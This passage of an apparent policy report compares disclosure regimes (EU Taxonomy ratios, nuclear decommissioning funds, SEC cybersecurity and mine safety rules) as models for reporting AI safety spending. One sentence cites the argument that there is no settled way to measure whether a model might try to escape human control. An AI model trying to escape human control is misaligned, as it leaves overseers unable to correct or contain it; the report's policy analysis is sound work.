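The operating ratio covers far less than total operating spending. Its denominator includes only direct costs of research and development, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repair, and the day-to-day servicing of physical assets. It leaves out raw materials and most salaries.

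Suppose the manufacturer has running costs of €900 million, of which only €80 million falls into these categories, and €20 million of that relates to the heat pump factory. The manufacturer's operating ratio is 25 percent, although the same €20 million is only 2.2 percent of all its running costs. A small denominator also makes the ratio volatile. If the manufacturer put off €30 million of repairs at its other factories, the ratio would rise to 40 percent.

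Development costs that a company capitalises count as capital expenditure, and research that it expenses counts as operating expenditure. The company is not allowed to count the same cost in both ratios, but a single project's costs can be split between them.

### What companies reported

Companies published only their eligible shares in 2022 and added their aligned shares from 2023. The memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the early results. By the end of October 2024, 2,180 companies outside the financial sector had reported on alignment. Their aligned capital expenditure for 2023 was €250 billion, 34 percent more than for 2022. Their aligned turnover grew by 25 percent, to €764 billion. More recently, the Commission put capital investment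 in aligned activities since 2021 at €1.2 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*.

The Commission, assessing its own policy, called the early results encouraging, both for data quality and for the amounts. The totals show only that thousands of companies can produce the figures and that the sums are large. They do not show the typical company's ratio or how much two steelmakers' ratios differ. The growth might come from new investment or from companies getting better at proving that existing projects qualify. The totals also do not show how much of the €250 billion companies would have invested without the Taxonomy, so they are not evidence that disclosure redirected any money.

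The ratio also depends heavily on a company's industry. The Commission gives figures of 36 percent for manufacturing, 33 percent for electricity supply and 9 percent for construction, which appear to be shares of all aligned turnover. The SEC's commissioners saw the same weakness in environmental spending figures in 1975.

Even a comparison within one industry can mislead. Companies that report no alignment often say the main reason is the difficulty of proving that they do no significant harm. *EU förenklar taxonomin*, an article in the Swedish trade publication Miljö & Utveckling, says that in the Commission's view, companies have reported a considerably lower aligned share because they could not prove that they met every criterion. If two manufacturers ran identical battery factories but only one had kept its suppliers' chemical records, that one could report 100 percent and the other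 zero. A reader who has only the ratio can't tell whether a low figure means that a company pollutes or that its paperwork is incomplete.

Banks and other financial companies began reporting in 2024, and their alignment was low. The Commission attributed this partly to a reporting process that was still developing. It also expects old loans to be less aligned than new ones.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

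The EU has since reduced what companies report and how many must report. The Commission adopted the first set of changes on 4 July 2025. They entered into force on 28 January 2026 and apply retrospectively from 1 January, as Mondaq's *Omnibus Update* explains. For their 2025 figures, companies could use the old or the new rules, provided they stated which.

The main change is a materiality threshold, under which a company no longer has to assess activities that together make up less than 10 percent of a ratio's denominator. The manufacturer with €500 million of investment could skip activities worth a total of less than €50 million. If those activities are in fact aligned, its published ratio could be almost 10 percentage points too low.

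Companies must still report the unassessed amount in a separate column, with an explanation, so readers know the most that could be missing. This is an advantage over the American rule on pollution control spending, which lets companies leave out immaterial amounts.

The threshold could also tempt companies to leave out their worst results. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), a set of non-binding answers to companies' questions, discusses a builder that works in six countries. Eligible new construction makes up 40 percent of its turnover. Construction worth 33.3 percent of turnover is aligned, and the other 6.7 percent, in one country, fails the tests. If the builder treated that country as immaterial, all its assessed construction would appear to be aligned, when in fact 83.3 percent of it is. The Commission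 says a company must assess a material activity as a whole.

Another provision lets a company skip the assessment of its operating expenditure if that spending is not material to its business model. The company then publishes the total and explains why it is immaterial. The Commission has not prescribed a method for judging materiality, so the company decides. The operating ratio may change again. In March 2026 the Commission asked for advice on revising it, and the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, replied on 29 October with its *Technical Advice on selected KPIs under the Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026).

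The second set of changes reduced the number of companies that must report. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and an average of more than 1,000 employees. WU Vienna, a university, notes that the same thresholds apply to the Taxonomy. According to the law firm Eubelius, the previous rules covered listed companies and any company that met two of three conditions: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. The consultancy Greenstep cites estimates that about 80 percent of the companies no longer have to report, but does not explain the basis for them.

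The Directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write its reporting provisions into national law (Linklaters, 2026). Companies that started reporting for 2024 but fall below the new thresholds can be exempted for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary.

EU law had envisaged moving from limited assurance, a fairly light check, to reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit. To spare companies the cost, the Directive drops the requirement to adopt standards for reasonable assurance. It also postpones the deadline for the limited assurance standards to July 2027.

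### Were the cuts a good idea?

The case for cutting the forms is strong. A company with one aligned activity used to report 78 data points and now reports 28. Many of the old entries were zeros in tables about gas and nuclear power. Most companies outside finance welcomed more flexibility on the operating expenditure ratio, which the Commission considers less useful than the other two for judging sustainability.

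Supporters of the higher size thresholds argue that the largest companies have the biggest effects and can best afford to report. The Directive cites an official report on European competitiveness that called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden". Many respondents to the Commission's consultation in early 2025 wanted the Commission to simplify the technical criteria as well.

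The Platform on Sustainable Finance, the Commission's advisory group, supported a materiality threshold but warned that combining it with the removal of so many companies could seriously undermine the Taxonomy as a way to steer investment and monitor where capital goes. A bank lending to a medium-sized maker of heat pumps may no longer have a ratio to rely on unless the company reports one voluntarily. The Commission has removed most such companies from the denominator of the banks' own ratios, which makes those ratios fairer but means they cover fewer companies.

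Readers seem to have lost little from the shorter forms. The cut in coverage is harder to justify on the evidence so far, because the Commission proposed it after only two years of alignment figures, and another year or two might have shown whether investors used them.

The changes to the criteria have a different drawback, which is that they can change a company's ratio when its activities have stayed the same. The original rules on chemicals also covered substances that companies had themselves classified as hazardous. By the Commission's count, about 10,000 substances met the relevant legal definition. The 2025 changes shortened the list to those that the European Chemicals Agency has formally identified as candidates for strict control. Companies mostly favoured this, while environmental groups and academics wanted a smaller change or none. If the manufacturer's undocumented chemical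 was on the long list but not on the short one, the battery factory becomes aligned and the ratio for the same investments rises from 16 to 40 percent. New definitions made the PACE series inconsistent over time in much the same way.

On 26 November 2026 the Commission adopted more changes of this kind, revising the criteria for all six objectives. Companies will be able to use existing environmental permits as evidence that they meet some of the criteria. The revision also drops the chemical criteria for certain transport and service activities, because companies can't always find out which chemicals are involved. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have four months to scrutinise the criteria and can take two more. The Brussels Times reports that the criteria will apply after this scrutiny period, whereas Kommersant's *Еврокомиссия упростила критерии таксономии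 ЕС* (2026) gives 2028.

### Why AI has no equivalent yet

An eligible ratio for AI safety would be feasible. A regulator could list kinds of work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying how they reach their answers, and require developers to report the share of their spending that went to them. The EU started this way, requiring only eligible ratios for the first year. But an eligible ratio would count spending on a useless test the same as spending on a careful one.

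An aligned ratio would need criteria for which safety spending meets the standard, and for much of AI safety nobody has agreed on any. For the Taxonomy, the Commission could draw on lists of hazardous chemicals and on environmental permits that other authorities already issued. There is no comparable list of training methods known to keep a model under human control, and Cotra argues that there isn't even a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape that control. A regulator that wrote criteria anyway would probably have to base them on what developers do now, and if a developer tried a better method, its ratio could fall.

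## Nuclear decommissioning: reporting funds against a required minimum

Owners of American nuclear reactors must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that they will have at least a set sum to clean up each plant after it closes. The EU Taxonomy sets no such minimum for the ratios that companies report. The reactor reports cover savings for future work, unlike reports that compare a utility's safety spending with a budget its regulator has approved.

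A reactor stops earning money from electricity when it closes for good, so an owner that has saved nothing for decommissioning might never finish it. Decommissioning means taking the reactor safely out of service and reducing its radioactivity until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can end its licence. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some owners dismantle the plant at once, which generally takes five years or more. Others maintain it for decades while the radioactivity decays. The NRC normally allows up to 60 years for the whole job.

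### Where the money can sit

The current regulation, 10 CFR 50.75, reprinted in the NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, accepts several forms of "financial assurance," which here means proof that the money will exist rather than verification by an auditor.

- Prepayment: the owner deposits the money before the plant starts operating.
- An external sinking fund: the owner pays in over the plant's life. It can rely on this alone only if it recovers the cost through regulated electricity prices or a charge that customers cannot avoid.
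- A promise by someone else to pay, such as a surety bond, a letter of credit or an insurance policy. A guarantee from a parent company also counts if the parent passes a financial test. Some owners can guarantee the money themselves.
- Contracts that oblige electricity buyers to pay for decommissioning whether or not the reactor runs.
- For federal owners, a statement that they will obtain the money when necessary.

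The NRC can also approve other arrangements it considers equivalent. Most owners use a trust fund that grows over the life of the reactor.

Prepaid money and sinking funds must be held in an account outside the owner's control. Before decommissioning starts, withdrawals for anything other than taxes and routine running costs require 30 working days' notice to the NRC, which can object. Until the work is finished, the money can go only to decommissioning or into another accepted form of funding.

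This separation avoids the joint-cost problem, because a dollar in the fund cannot also pay for a new turbine. The regulation still has to define which work the minimum covers. The minimum excludes the cost of removing spent fuel and demolishing uncontaminated buildings, so an owner who meets it may still face other large bills.

### Calculating the minimum

The formula uses only the reactor's type and its thermal power, which is the heat it produces. The minimum is higher for a boiling water reactor than for a pressurised water reactor, because the water that passes through the core turns to steam and drives the turbine, contaminating more of the plant. In a pressurised water reactor, that water stays in a closed loop. The amounts below are in January 1986 dollars, and P is the thermal power in megawatts.

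| Thermal power | Pressurised water reactor | Boiling water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 megawatts or more | $105 million | $135 million |
| 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts | $(75 + 0.0088P) million | $(104 + 0.009P) million |
| Under 1,200 megawatts | $85.6 million (uses P = 1,200) | $114.8 million (uses P = 1,200) |

A pressurised water reactor of 3,500 megawatts therefore starts at $105 million, and one of 3,000 megawatts at $101.4 million. Every year the owner must multiply the base amount by a factor of at least

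0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B show how many times higher the costs of labour, energy and waste burial are than in 1986. The first two come from regional government statistics and the third from an NRC report on burial charges.

If labour now costs three times as much as in 1986, energy twice as much and burial ten times as much, the factor is 1.95 + 0.26 + 2.20 = 4.41. The minimum for the larger reactor then rises from $105 million to about $463 million. These values are illustrative, but the result is realistic.

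 For three reactors in 2010, GAO lists formula amounts between $447 million and $616 million.

Burial makes up 22 percent of the base amount but half of the adjusted amount. If burial charges fell by a fifth, the required minimum would drop by about $46 million without any change at the plant.

The owner can hold less than the full $463 million today because it can count future investment earnings of up to 2 percent a year above inflation. If the reactor will close in 20 years, $312 million is enough. At 4 percent, $211 million would be enough, so the permitted return matters almost as much as the formula. An owner can assume more than 2 percent only if the authority that sets its electricity prices has approved a higher rate.

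### What happens when a fund falls short

Owners report to the NRC by 31 March at least every two years, or every year if the plant is within five years of closing or they are involved in a merger. Each report gives the required amount, the amount saved, a schedule for collecting the rest, and the assumptions about costs and earnings.

After a plant closes, its owner reports each year what it has spent, any difference between estimated and actual costs, what remains in the fund and what the rest of the work will cost. Disclosures under the SEC's 1976 rule on pollution control did not let readers compare estimated and actual costs.

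If a decommissioning fund looks too small, NRC staff project how much it will grow. If the projected amount still falls short, a second reviewer checks the finding and the agency can ask the owner for more information. The owner must correct a shortfall by the time its next report is due (Kock 2026, *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*). The owner can pay more into the fund, obtain a guarantee from its parent company, or close the gap through investment growth. The NRC can also change the owner's payment schedule.

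In its 2009 review, after financial markets had fallen, the NRC found that 27 of the 104 operating reactors had decommissioning funds below the required minimum. The shortfalls totaled more than $2.4 billion, an average of about $90 million per reactor. The market decline was only part of the cause.

In the 2025 reports, none of the 94 operating reactors had a shortfall. Their funds held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, an average of nearly $900 million per reactor. This result does not show how much the NRC's demands contributed, because rising markets can close a gap without new money from the owner, and a licence renewal gives the fund more years to grow.

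Meeting the requirement also doesn't always mean having the cash. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* gives fund balances for 21 of the 23 reactors in decommissioning, and six of them had less than the estimated cost of the remaining work. All 23 still satisfied the NRC:

- Fermi 1 had $3.1 million for work that should cost $27.5 million. The energy company DTE covered the gap with a $35 million guarantee.
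- Peach Bottom 1 had $179 million against $259 million. Its owner can adjust a charge on electricity customers to make up the difference.
- Three Mile Island 1 had $633 million against $892 million, but its owner does not expect to finish until 2081. At 2 percent above inflation, an untouched fund would close that gap in a little over 17 years.

For years, the NRC accepted the fund balances that owners reported without checking them. After its inspector general criticised this in 2006, staff compared reported balances with bank statements in 136 reviews and told GAO that they found no overstated balance. GAO was less sure, because in 49 reviews the staff had ticked both "yes" and "no" on the form, or neither. GAO reports that the NRC later wrote a nine-step procedure and now makes spot checks as needed.

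### Does the formula match the cost?

The formula comes from two cost studies, published in 1978 and 1980. They examined the Trojan plant in Oregon and a plant at Hanford, Washington, according to Power Magazine. The NRC put the formula into its regulations in 1988. Two more studies updated the technical basis in the 1990s, but a later NRC study acknowledges that the agency did not use them to revise the formula.

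GAO compared the formula with the more detailed estimates that owners had made for 12 particular reactors. The formula covered between 57 and 103 percent of the owner's estimate, and 76 percent or less at five of the reactors. These are five of the 12 comparisons:

| Year of estimates | Formula amount | Owner's estimate | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $474 million | $836 million | 57 percent |
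| 2008 | $346 million | $538 million | 64 percent |
| 2008 | $346 million | $488 million | 71 percent |
| 2010 | $616 million | $711 million | 87 percent |
| 2008 | $521 million | $506 million | 103 percent |

The second and third reactors had the same minimum, although their owners' estimates differed by $50 million. The formula uses only reactor type and power, so it cannot account for differences such as how contaminated a site is. The most striking gap was at Indian Point 3 in New York, according to SEJ's *N.R.C. Skimps on Financial Oversight, Audit Says*.

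The NRC replied that the formula was meant to secure the "bulk" of the money rather than predict the actual cost. When GAO asked it to define "bulk", the agency at first refused, arguing that its regulatory system was comprehensive enough without a definition. In 2014, NRC officials said the word meant the low end of the range of decommissioning costs, which implies that most owners should expect to pay more than the minimum. The NRC also commissioned a new study from a national laboratory, and its staff then decided not to revise the formula.

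The NRC's main defence is that the formula is only a starting point. About five years before a planned closure, the owner must submit a more detailed estimate. This sensibly avoids making every owner pay for a detailed study decades in advance, but it can reveal a funding gap very late. An owner that discovered a $362 million gap, the largest in GAO's comparison, would have to find more than $70 million a year for five years, before counting investment earnings. If the plant closed early, the owner might submit the detailed estimate as late as two years after the plant stopped earning income.

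The comparison is also limited because owners' estimates may differ from final costs. In October 2022, the NRC estimated that decommissioning generally cost $300 million to $400 million. Yet at the end of 2024, nine of the 23 reactors in decommissioning had more than $400 million of work left, by their latest estimates, and San Onofre 3 in California had $1.5 billion left. Reactors leave this group when the work is done, so slow and expensive projects are probably overrepresented. Still, these figures give little reason to dismiss GAO's concern.

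The formula may instead require too much money for small reactors. The minimum for a pressurised water reactor of 250 megawatts is the same as for one of 1,200 megawatts, and is 81 percent of the minimum for one of 3,400 megawatts. In July 2026 the NRC proposed allowing design-specific estimates, subject to its approval, in place of the formula for certain new reactors. Power Magazine reports that the NRC called requiring more money than a reactor needs "financially limiting and unnecessary". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 29 December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

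### No comparable sum for AI

The NRC uses disclosure only to monitor whether owners are on track to save enough. The money accumulates because the regulation requires owners to save a particular sum and hold it in a separate fund, and allows the agency to demand more. A rule that only required AI developers to publish their safety budgets would have none of these provisions.

A regulator that ordered an AI developer to put money into a separate fund would have no good basis for choosing the amount. Nuclear decommissioning ends when the licence is terminated, and engineers can estimate the labour, energy and waste burial needed to reach that point. Even so, the formula covered just over half of one owner's estimate. AI safety research has no agreed end point, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what it would cost to make a frontier model safe. The proposed 25 percent minimum for safety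 computing, borrowed from nuclear plants, does not measure how much work AI safety requires.

If a developer went bankrupt, someone would still have to guard or destroy the files containing its most dangerous models. A fund might suit this narrower job, and a regulator could at least ask for an estimate of the cost.

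## Cybersecurity: describing governance without reporting budgets

The SEC requires registrants to describe who manages their cybersecurity risk and how, but not to report what they spend on it, whereas a reactor's owner must report the balance of its decommissioning fund. Unlike the weather note, the cybersecurity rule took effect, and companies have published thousands of such descriptions since 2024.

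### What companies must report

The rule that the SEC (2023) adopted in July 2023 has two main parts. Item 106 of Regulation S-K applies to the annual report, where a registrant must describe:

- its processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats, including whether it uses outside assessors or auditors and whether it has processes for risks that come from its suppliers;
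- whether such risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to;
- how the board oversees the risks, including any committee responsible for them and how that committee learns about them;
- which managers are responsible for the risks, and what expertise they have.

Companies put these descriptions in a section of the 10-K called Item 1C, outside the audited financial statements.

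The other part, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Suppose the glassworks discovers on a Monday that hackers have stolen its customer records, and decides on Friday of the following week that the theft is material. It then has until the next Thursday to describe the nature, scope and timing of the theft and its material effects. A company could gain time by putting off the decision, so the rule also requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

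The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. Many commenters wanted to exclude systems owned by other firms, but the SEC replied that a company could then avoid reporting by contracting out all its information technology. A rule for AI would need similar wording to cover developers that rent their computing.

### What the SEC dropped

The SEC's 2022 proposal came closer to covering spending. It would have required companies to say whether and how they considered cybersecurity risks in their business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation. The final rule has no such requirement.

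| Subject | Proposal, 2022 | Final rule, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk | Policies and procedures | Processes, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them |
| Financial planning and capital allocation | Whether and how cybersecurity risk enters them | Dropped |
| Prevention, detection and recovery plans | Whether the company has them | Dropped |
| Earlier incidents | Whether they led to changes in governance, policies or technology | Dropped |
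| Board oversight | Who is responsible, how they stay informed, how often they discuss it, and its place in financial oversight | Any responsible committee, and how it stays informed |
| Directors' cybersecurity expertise | Any expertise on the board | Dropped |

Even the proposed question about capital allocation would not have required companies to disclose their cybersecurity budgets. A company could have answered, without giving a figure, that it considers cybersecurity when it plans its spending each year. In its main explanation of the cuts, the SEC names several other deleted items but not this one, so its reasons for deleting the question have to be inferred from what it wrote about the rule as a whole.

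A few commenters asked the SEC to make companies quantify their exposure to cybersecurity risk through independent assessments. Another wanted metrics for judging companies' systems but did not say which. The SEC was "not persuaded" that any such metrics should be mandatory, and said commenters had not identified any that would be appropriate to require at that time. Companies could still publish them voluntarily.

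The SEC rejected mandatory metrics in general. The requests it describes in that discussion were about risk, audits and technical standards, and none was for a security budget. The discussion is therefore not a decision against reporting budgets, although a budget requirement would have faced some of the same objections.

One of those objections was that detailed disclosure would help attackers. The SEC agreed that extensive public information about a company's defences could help them, so it removed recovery plans and similar details from the required disclosures. A spending total would reveal much less than a recovery plan, but a very low total might attract hackers looking for an easy target. One commenter made a similar argument about companies that admit to having no cybersecurity policies.

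Several commenters had wanted companies with no cybersecurity processes to say so explicitly. The SEC instead required companies to describe their processes "if any", and expected investors to draw their own conclusions if a company reported a material risk but described no processes for managing it. Readers then have to guess what the omission means, as they do with blank R&D figures.

Critics also feared that companies would design their security around the SEC's list of topics. The SEC replied that its purpose was to inform investors, "not to influence whether and how companies manage their cybersecurity risk". Its commissioners had taken a similar position on environmental disclosure in 1975. A reformer who wants a published safety budget to embarrass companies into spending more would have trouble using this rationale to justify it.

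The SEC dropped its proposal to make companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise because it thought that managers mostly design and run security, and that directors with broad experience can often oversee them. Commenters had also warned of a shortage of qualified people, and one said that recruiting an expert to the board might divert money from a company's defences.

### Peirce's dissent

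In her dissent from the rule, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, Commissioner Hester Peirce argued that the law already required companies to disclose material cybersecurity risks and incidents. In her view, the SEC had abandoned financial materiality as the limit on its authority without replacing it with an intelligible one. She thought the rule read like "a test run" for prescriptive rules on an endless list of fashionable topics.

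Peirce also called the governance requirements a compliance checklist that the SEC was not qualified to write. She expected companies to spend money matching each other's published practices instead of fighting threats as they saw fit. She cited research finding that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies' descriptions of their risks became less distinctive and closer to the SEC's own wording.

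She worried most that the rule would help criminals. They could use the annual descriptions to choose which companies to attack, and a successful attacker could learn from an incident report what the victim knew and how large a ransom it might pay. The SEC acknowledged these risks but could not quantify them.

The two sides also disagreed widely about the cost of complying. One commenter estimated it at up to $523 million initially and $308 million a year afterwards. The SEC considered this a significant overestimate and put the annual cost of outside professionals at $16 million across all companies. The figures are not directly comparable, because the commenter was assessing the longer proposal and the $16 million covers only part of the cost. Peirce thought the true direct cost would be higher than the SEC's estimate.

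### What companies have written

Companies began filing the new descriptions in annual reports for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023. They mostly complied, and many of the early descriptions were similar. Among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, 85 percent of those that had filed by the end of January 2024 disclosed that they had a chief information security officer, according to a DLA Piper study cited in *The Other Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2024).

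Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Survey of Form 10-K Cybersecurity Disclosures by S&P 100 Cos* (2024) found that large companies' disclosures averaged 980 words and ranged from 368 to 2,023. Most of the companies followed the order of the rule, with one part on risk management and another on governance.

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026), the most thorough study so far, covers 3,440 companies' filings from 2024. The cybersecurity disclosures averaged 739 words. The largest companies wrote about 900 words and the smallest about 500.

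To measure padding, the two researchers had a language model summarise each section and compared the lengths. The summaries were on average 59 percent shorter, a smaller reduction than the 79 percent an earlier study found when it used the same method on management's discussion of the year's results. To measure specificity, they counted details such as names, dates, numbers and abbreviations. They found about five per 100 words, which is low but in line with earlier research on risk disclosures.

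Companies also tended to write longer and more specific sections when similar companies did. This fits Peirce's prediction that companies would copy each other, although similar companies also face similar risks. The law firm Mayer Brown used generative AI to produce a template from a large sample of the filings and published it in *Reporting Cybersecurity Under New Rules*. Companies can now start from this template, though the firm cautioned that it was no substitute for a tailored description.

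More worrying for anyone comparing companies, neither past cyberattacks nor known weaknesses in information technology controls had a measurable effect on how long or specific a company's section was, once the researchers accounted for its other characteristics. Companies whose annual reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific sections, which the researchers interpret as caution about lawsuits.

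Still, most of the text was new. Before the rule, companies wrote about cybersecurity mainly in the risk factors section of the 10-K, where three-quarters of the relevant sentences described possible harm. The typical company kept about the same number of sentences there and added 29 in Item 1C. About 43 percent of the new text covered processes for managing risk, 20 percent covered board oversight and 13 percent covered management's role. Investors could learn who was in charge of cybersecurity at companies that had never disclosed it.

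Investors don't seem to have done much with this information. In a sample of 1,204 filings, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that neither the length nor the specificity of the section was associated with unusual movements in share prices or trading over the three days around filing. This test could have missed an effect that was the same for every company. But they also found that American companies' calls with analysts did not discuss cybersecurity significantly more after the rule, relative to calls by foreign companies it did not cover.

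The study covers only the first year, and annual governance reports may be useful even if they don't move share prices. Four industry experts told the researchers that the rule mainly helped companies internally, by making them document who was responsible for what. The experts also said the published text was better suited to showing compliance than to explaining how a company operates. If the text is that general, hackers probably learn little from it either. This weakens Peirce's argument about the annual descriptions, but not the one about incident reports.

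Research on the SEC's earlier, voluntary guidance suggests that disclosure can also lose value when nearly every company makes the same statement, because readers can't use it to tell companies apart. Few companies wrote about cybersecurity risk before 2011, and those that did were more likely to suffer an attack later. After the SEC issued its guidance, many more companies wrote about the risk, and this link weakened, according to the literature review in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025).

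### Proposals to trim the rule

The SEC may soon scale back Item 106. It is reviewing all of Regulation S-K, and in early 2026 Commissioner Uyeda suggested streamlining the cybersecurity item, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

On 10 April 2026 five banking and securities associations went further and asked the SEC to rescind both Item 106 and Item 1.05. If the SEC keeps them, the associations want it to define "incident" by actual impact, as bank regulators' rules do, and to give companies' cybersecurity disclosures explicit legal protection, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). Their main objection, as freewritings.law summarises it, is that Item 106 gives one risk outsized weight. Uyeda had objected to the weather note for the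 same reason.

The SEC has not yet acted on these requests. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, reforms of Regulation S-K's business, risk and governance requirements were still to come as of late November 2026. The evidence from the first year supports shortening Item 106 more than abolishing Item 1.05, because many studies have found that share prices fall when companies announce breaches.

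### New York asks whether the money is enough

By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services requires a firm's senior governing body, usually its board, to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to implement and maintain an effective cybersecurity programme. The department, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state, added this requirement to its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, in November 2023.

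The regulation sets no minimum, does not define "sufficient", and does not require firms to publish their budgets. But it does require the board to consider whether the budget is large enough, which Item 106 does not address. Each year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must also certify to the department that the firm materially complied with the regulation, or acknowledge that it did not.

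Suppose a bank's security chief asks for $60 million, receives $40 million and warns the board that this leaves old systems unprotected. Under Item 106, the bank could truthfully report that an experienced officer briefs the board regularly. Under Part 500, the board would have to confirm that $40 million was sufficient despite the warning. If hackers later got in through those systems, the department could ask the directors why they had confirmed that the budget was sufficient.

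The confirmation could also become standard wording, since a board can approve a sentence in a few minutes. Its value depends on whether the department examines the reasons behind it, and the public sees neither the budget nor those reasons.

### The same paragraph from two AI developers

A legislature could adapt Item 106 for AI safety fairly quickly because it would not have to define safety spending, divide joint training costs or choose a denominator. Developers could begin reporting within a year, as companies did for cybersecurity.

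Two AI developers with very different safety budgets could give nearly identical descriptions of their governance. Suppose each reports that a board committee oversees safety, that a qualified executive briefs it every quarter, and that outside experts test each model. One spends $500 million a year on safety and the other $50 million. Both descriptions are true, and either would remain true if the developer halved its budget. A reader could find out whom to hold responsible for safety, but not how much money that person has to spend on it.

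A confirmation like New York's would help, particularly if the regulator also received the safety team's budget request and the amount the board approved. The regulator could compare the two figures without an industry-wide definition of safety spending, since both would come from the same developer and cover the same work. Judging whether the approved amount was sufficient would be much harder than in cybersecurity, because there is no agreed standard for an effective AI safety programme. A safety team that knew the regulator would see its request might also face pressure to ask for less.

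## Mine safety: publishing violations and deaths in financial reports

Since 2010, US law has required companies that operate mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to publish figures for each mine, including how many serious violations government inspectors found and how many people died. Careless companies can describe their cybersecurity in much the same words as careful ones, but the mine figures leave less room for this. The law doesn't require companies to disclose what they spent on safety, but it is a useful precedent because economists could compare mines it covered with mines it didn't. They found that injuries fell further at the covered mines.

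On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which mostly reformed financial regulation but included a mine safety provision, Section 1503, added by Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia. The provision's reporting requirement took effect within weeks, and in late 2011 the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* put the details into Item 104 of Regulation S-K.

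### What a company lists for each mine

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, must inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. An inspector who finds a violation issues a citation or an order under a particular section of the mine safety law. Item 104 requires the company to count the more serious violations.

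The table shows what Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate that owns coal mines through its energy business, reported for one underground mine in Wyoming.

| Item | Meaning | Bridger underground mine, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant and substantial" citations | Violations reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness | 47 |
| Section 104(b) orders | The operator did not fix a cited violation in time, so workers must leave | 0 |
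| Section 104(d) citations and orders | The operator's "unwarrantable failure" to follow the standards | 2 |
| Flagrant violations | Reckless or repeated failure to deal with a known violation that caused, or could have caused, death or serious injury | 0 |
| Imminent danger orders | Workers must leave until the danger is over | 1 |
| Proposed penalties | Everything MSHA proposed that year, for any type of violation | $219,000 |
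| Deaths | All deaths at the mine, unless MSHA finds that mining did not cause them | 0 |
| Legal actions | Cases before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal | 11 pending, 19 begun, 19 resolved |

The company must also name any mine that MSHA has notified of a pattern of serious violations or a potential pattern. It must sort its pending cases into six types, such as challenges to penalties and miners' complaints of discrimination.

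Companies report these figures in Exhibit 95 of their annual report (Form 10-K) and each quarterly report, and a short statement in the main text directs readers to the exhibit. The exhibit is outside the audited financial statements, but the company's top executives must certify the whole report, and the company is as liable for false statements in the exhibit as for those elsewhere in the filing. According to PolicyRisk, breaking the mine safety reporting rules can bring the same penalties as breaking the main law on securities trading.

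A company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, a notice of a pattern of violations, or a notice of a potential pattern. The company gives the date, the type of order or notice, and the name and location of the mine. Foreign companies that don't use Form 8-K report these events only in their annual reports.

The rule covers only mines in the United States, because Section 1503 takes its definition of a mine from the federal mine safety law, which doesn't apply abroad. The SEC also thought that figures from different countries would be hard to compare. A company's figures also exclude citations that MSHA issues to independent contractors at its mines. If the contractor is not a registrant, the citation appears in no filing.

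### Small sums and old news

Item 104 has no materiality test. Berkshire Hathaway had to report penalties of $219,000, which could hardly matter to an investor in the company, along with rows of zeros for the clay pits that supply its brick business. It could have left all this out under the 1976 rule on pollution control spending. The SEC thought four business days was enough time to file a Form 8-K because the triggering events are clear and management doesn't have to quickly judge materiality.

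Nearly everything in the exhibit was already public. MSHA has run an online database of inspections, violations and injuries at each mine since 2000, as Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. The agency typically posts inspection results within 24 hours, before any company files them with the SEC.

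This made the rule cheap to follow. The SEC estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,775 hours of staff time and about $1.1 million on outside professionals each year. It had first estimated 1,677 hours, but the mining company Rio Tinto said the true burden would be 10 to 15 times that. Even 15 times the first estimate would be about 25,000 hours a year across roughly 130 companies.

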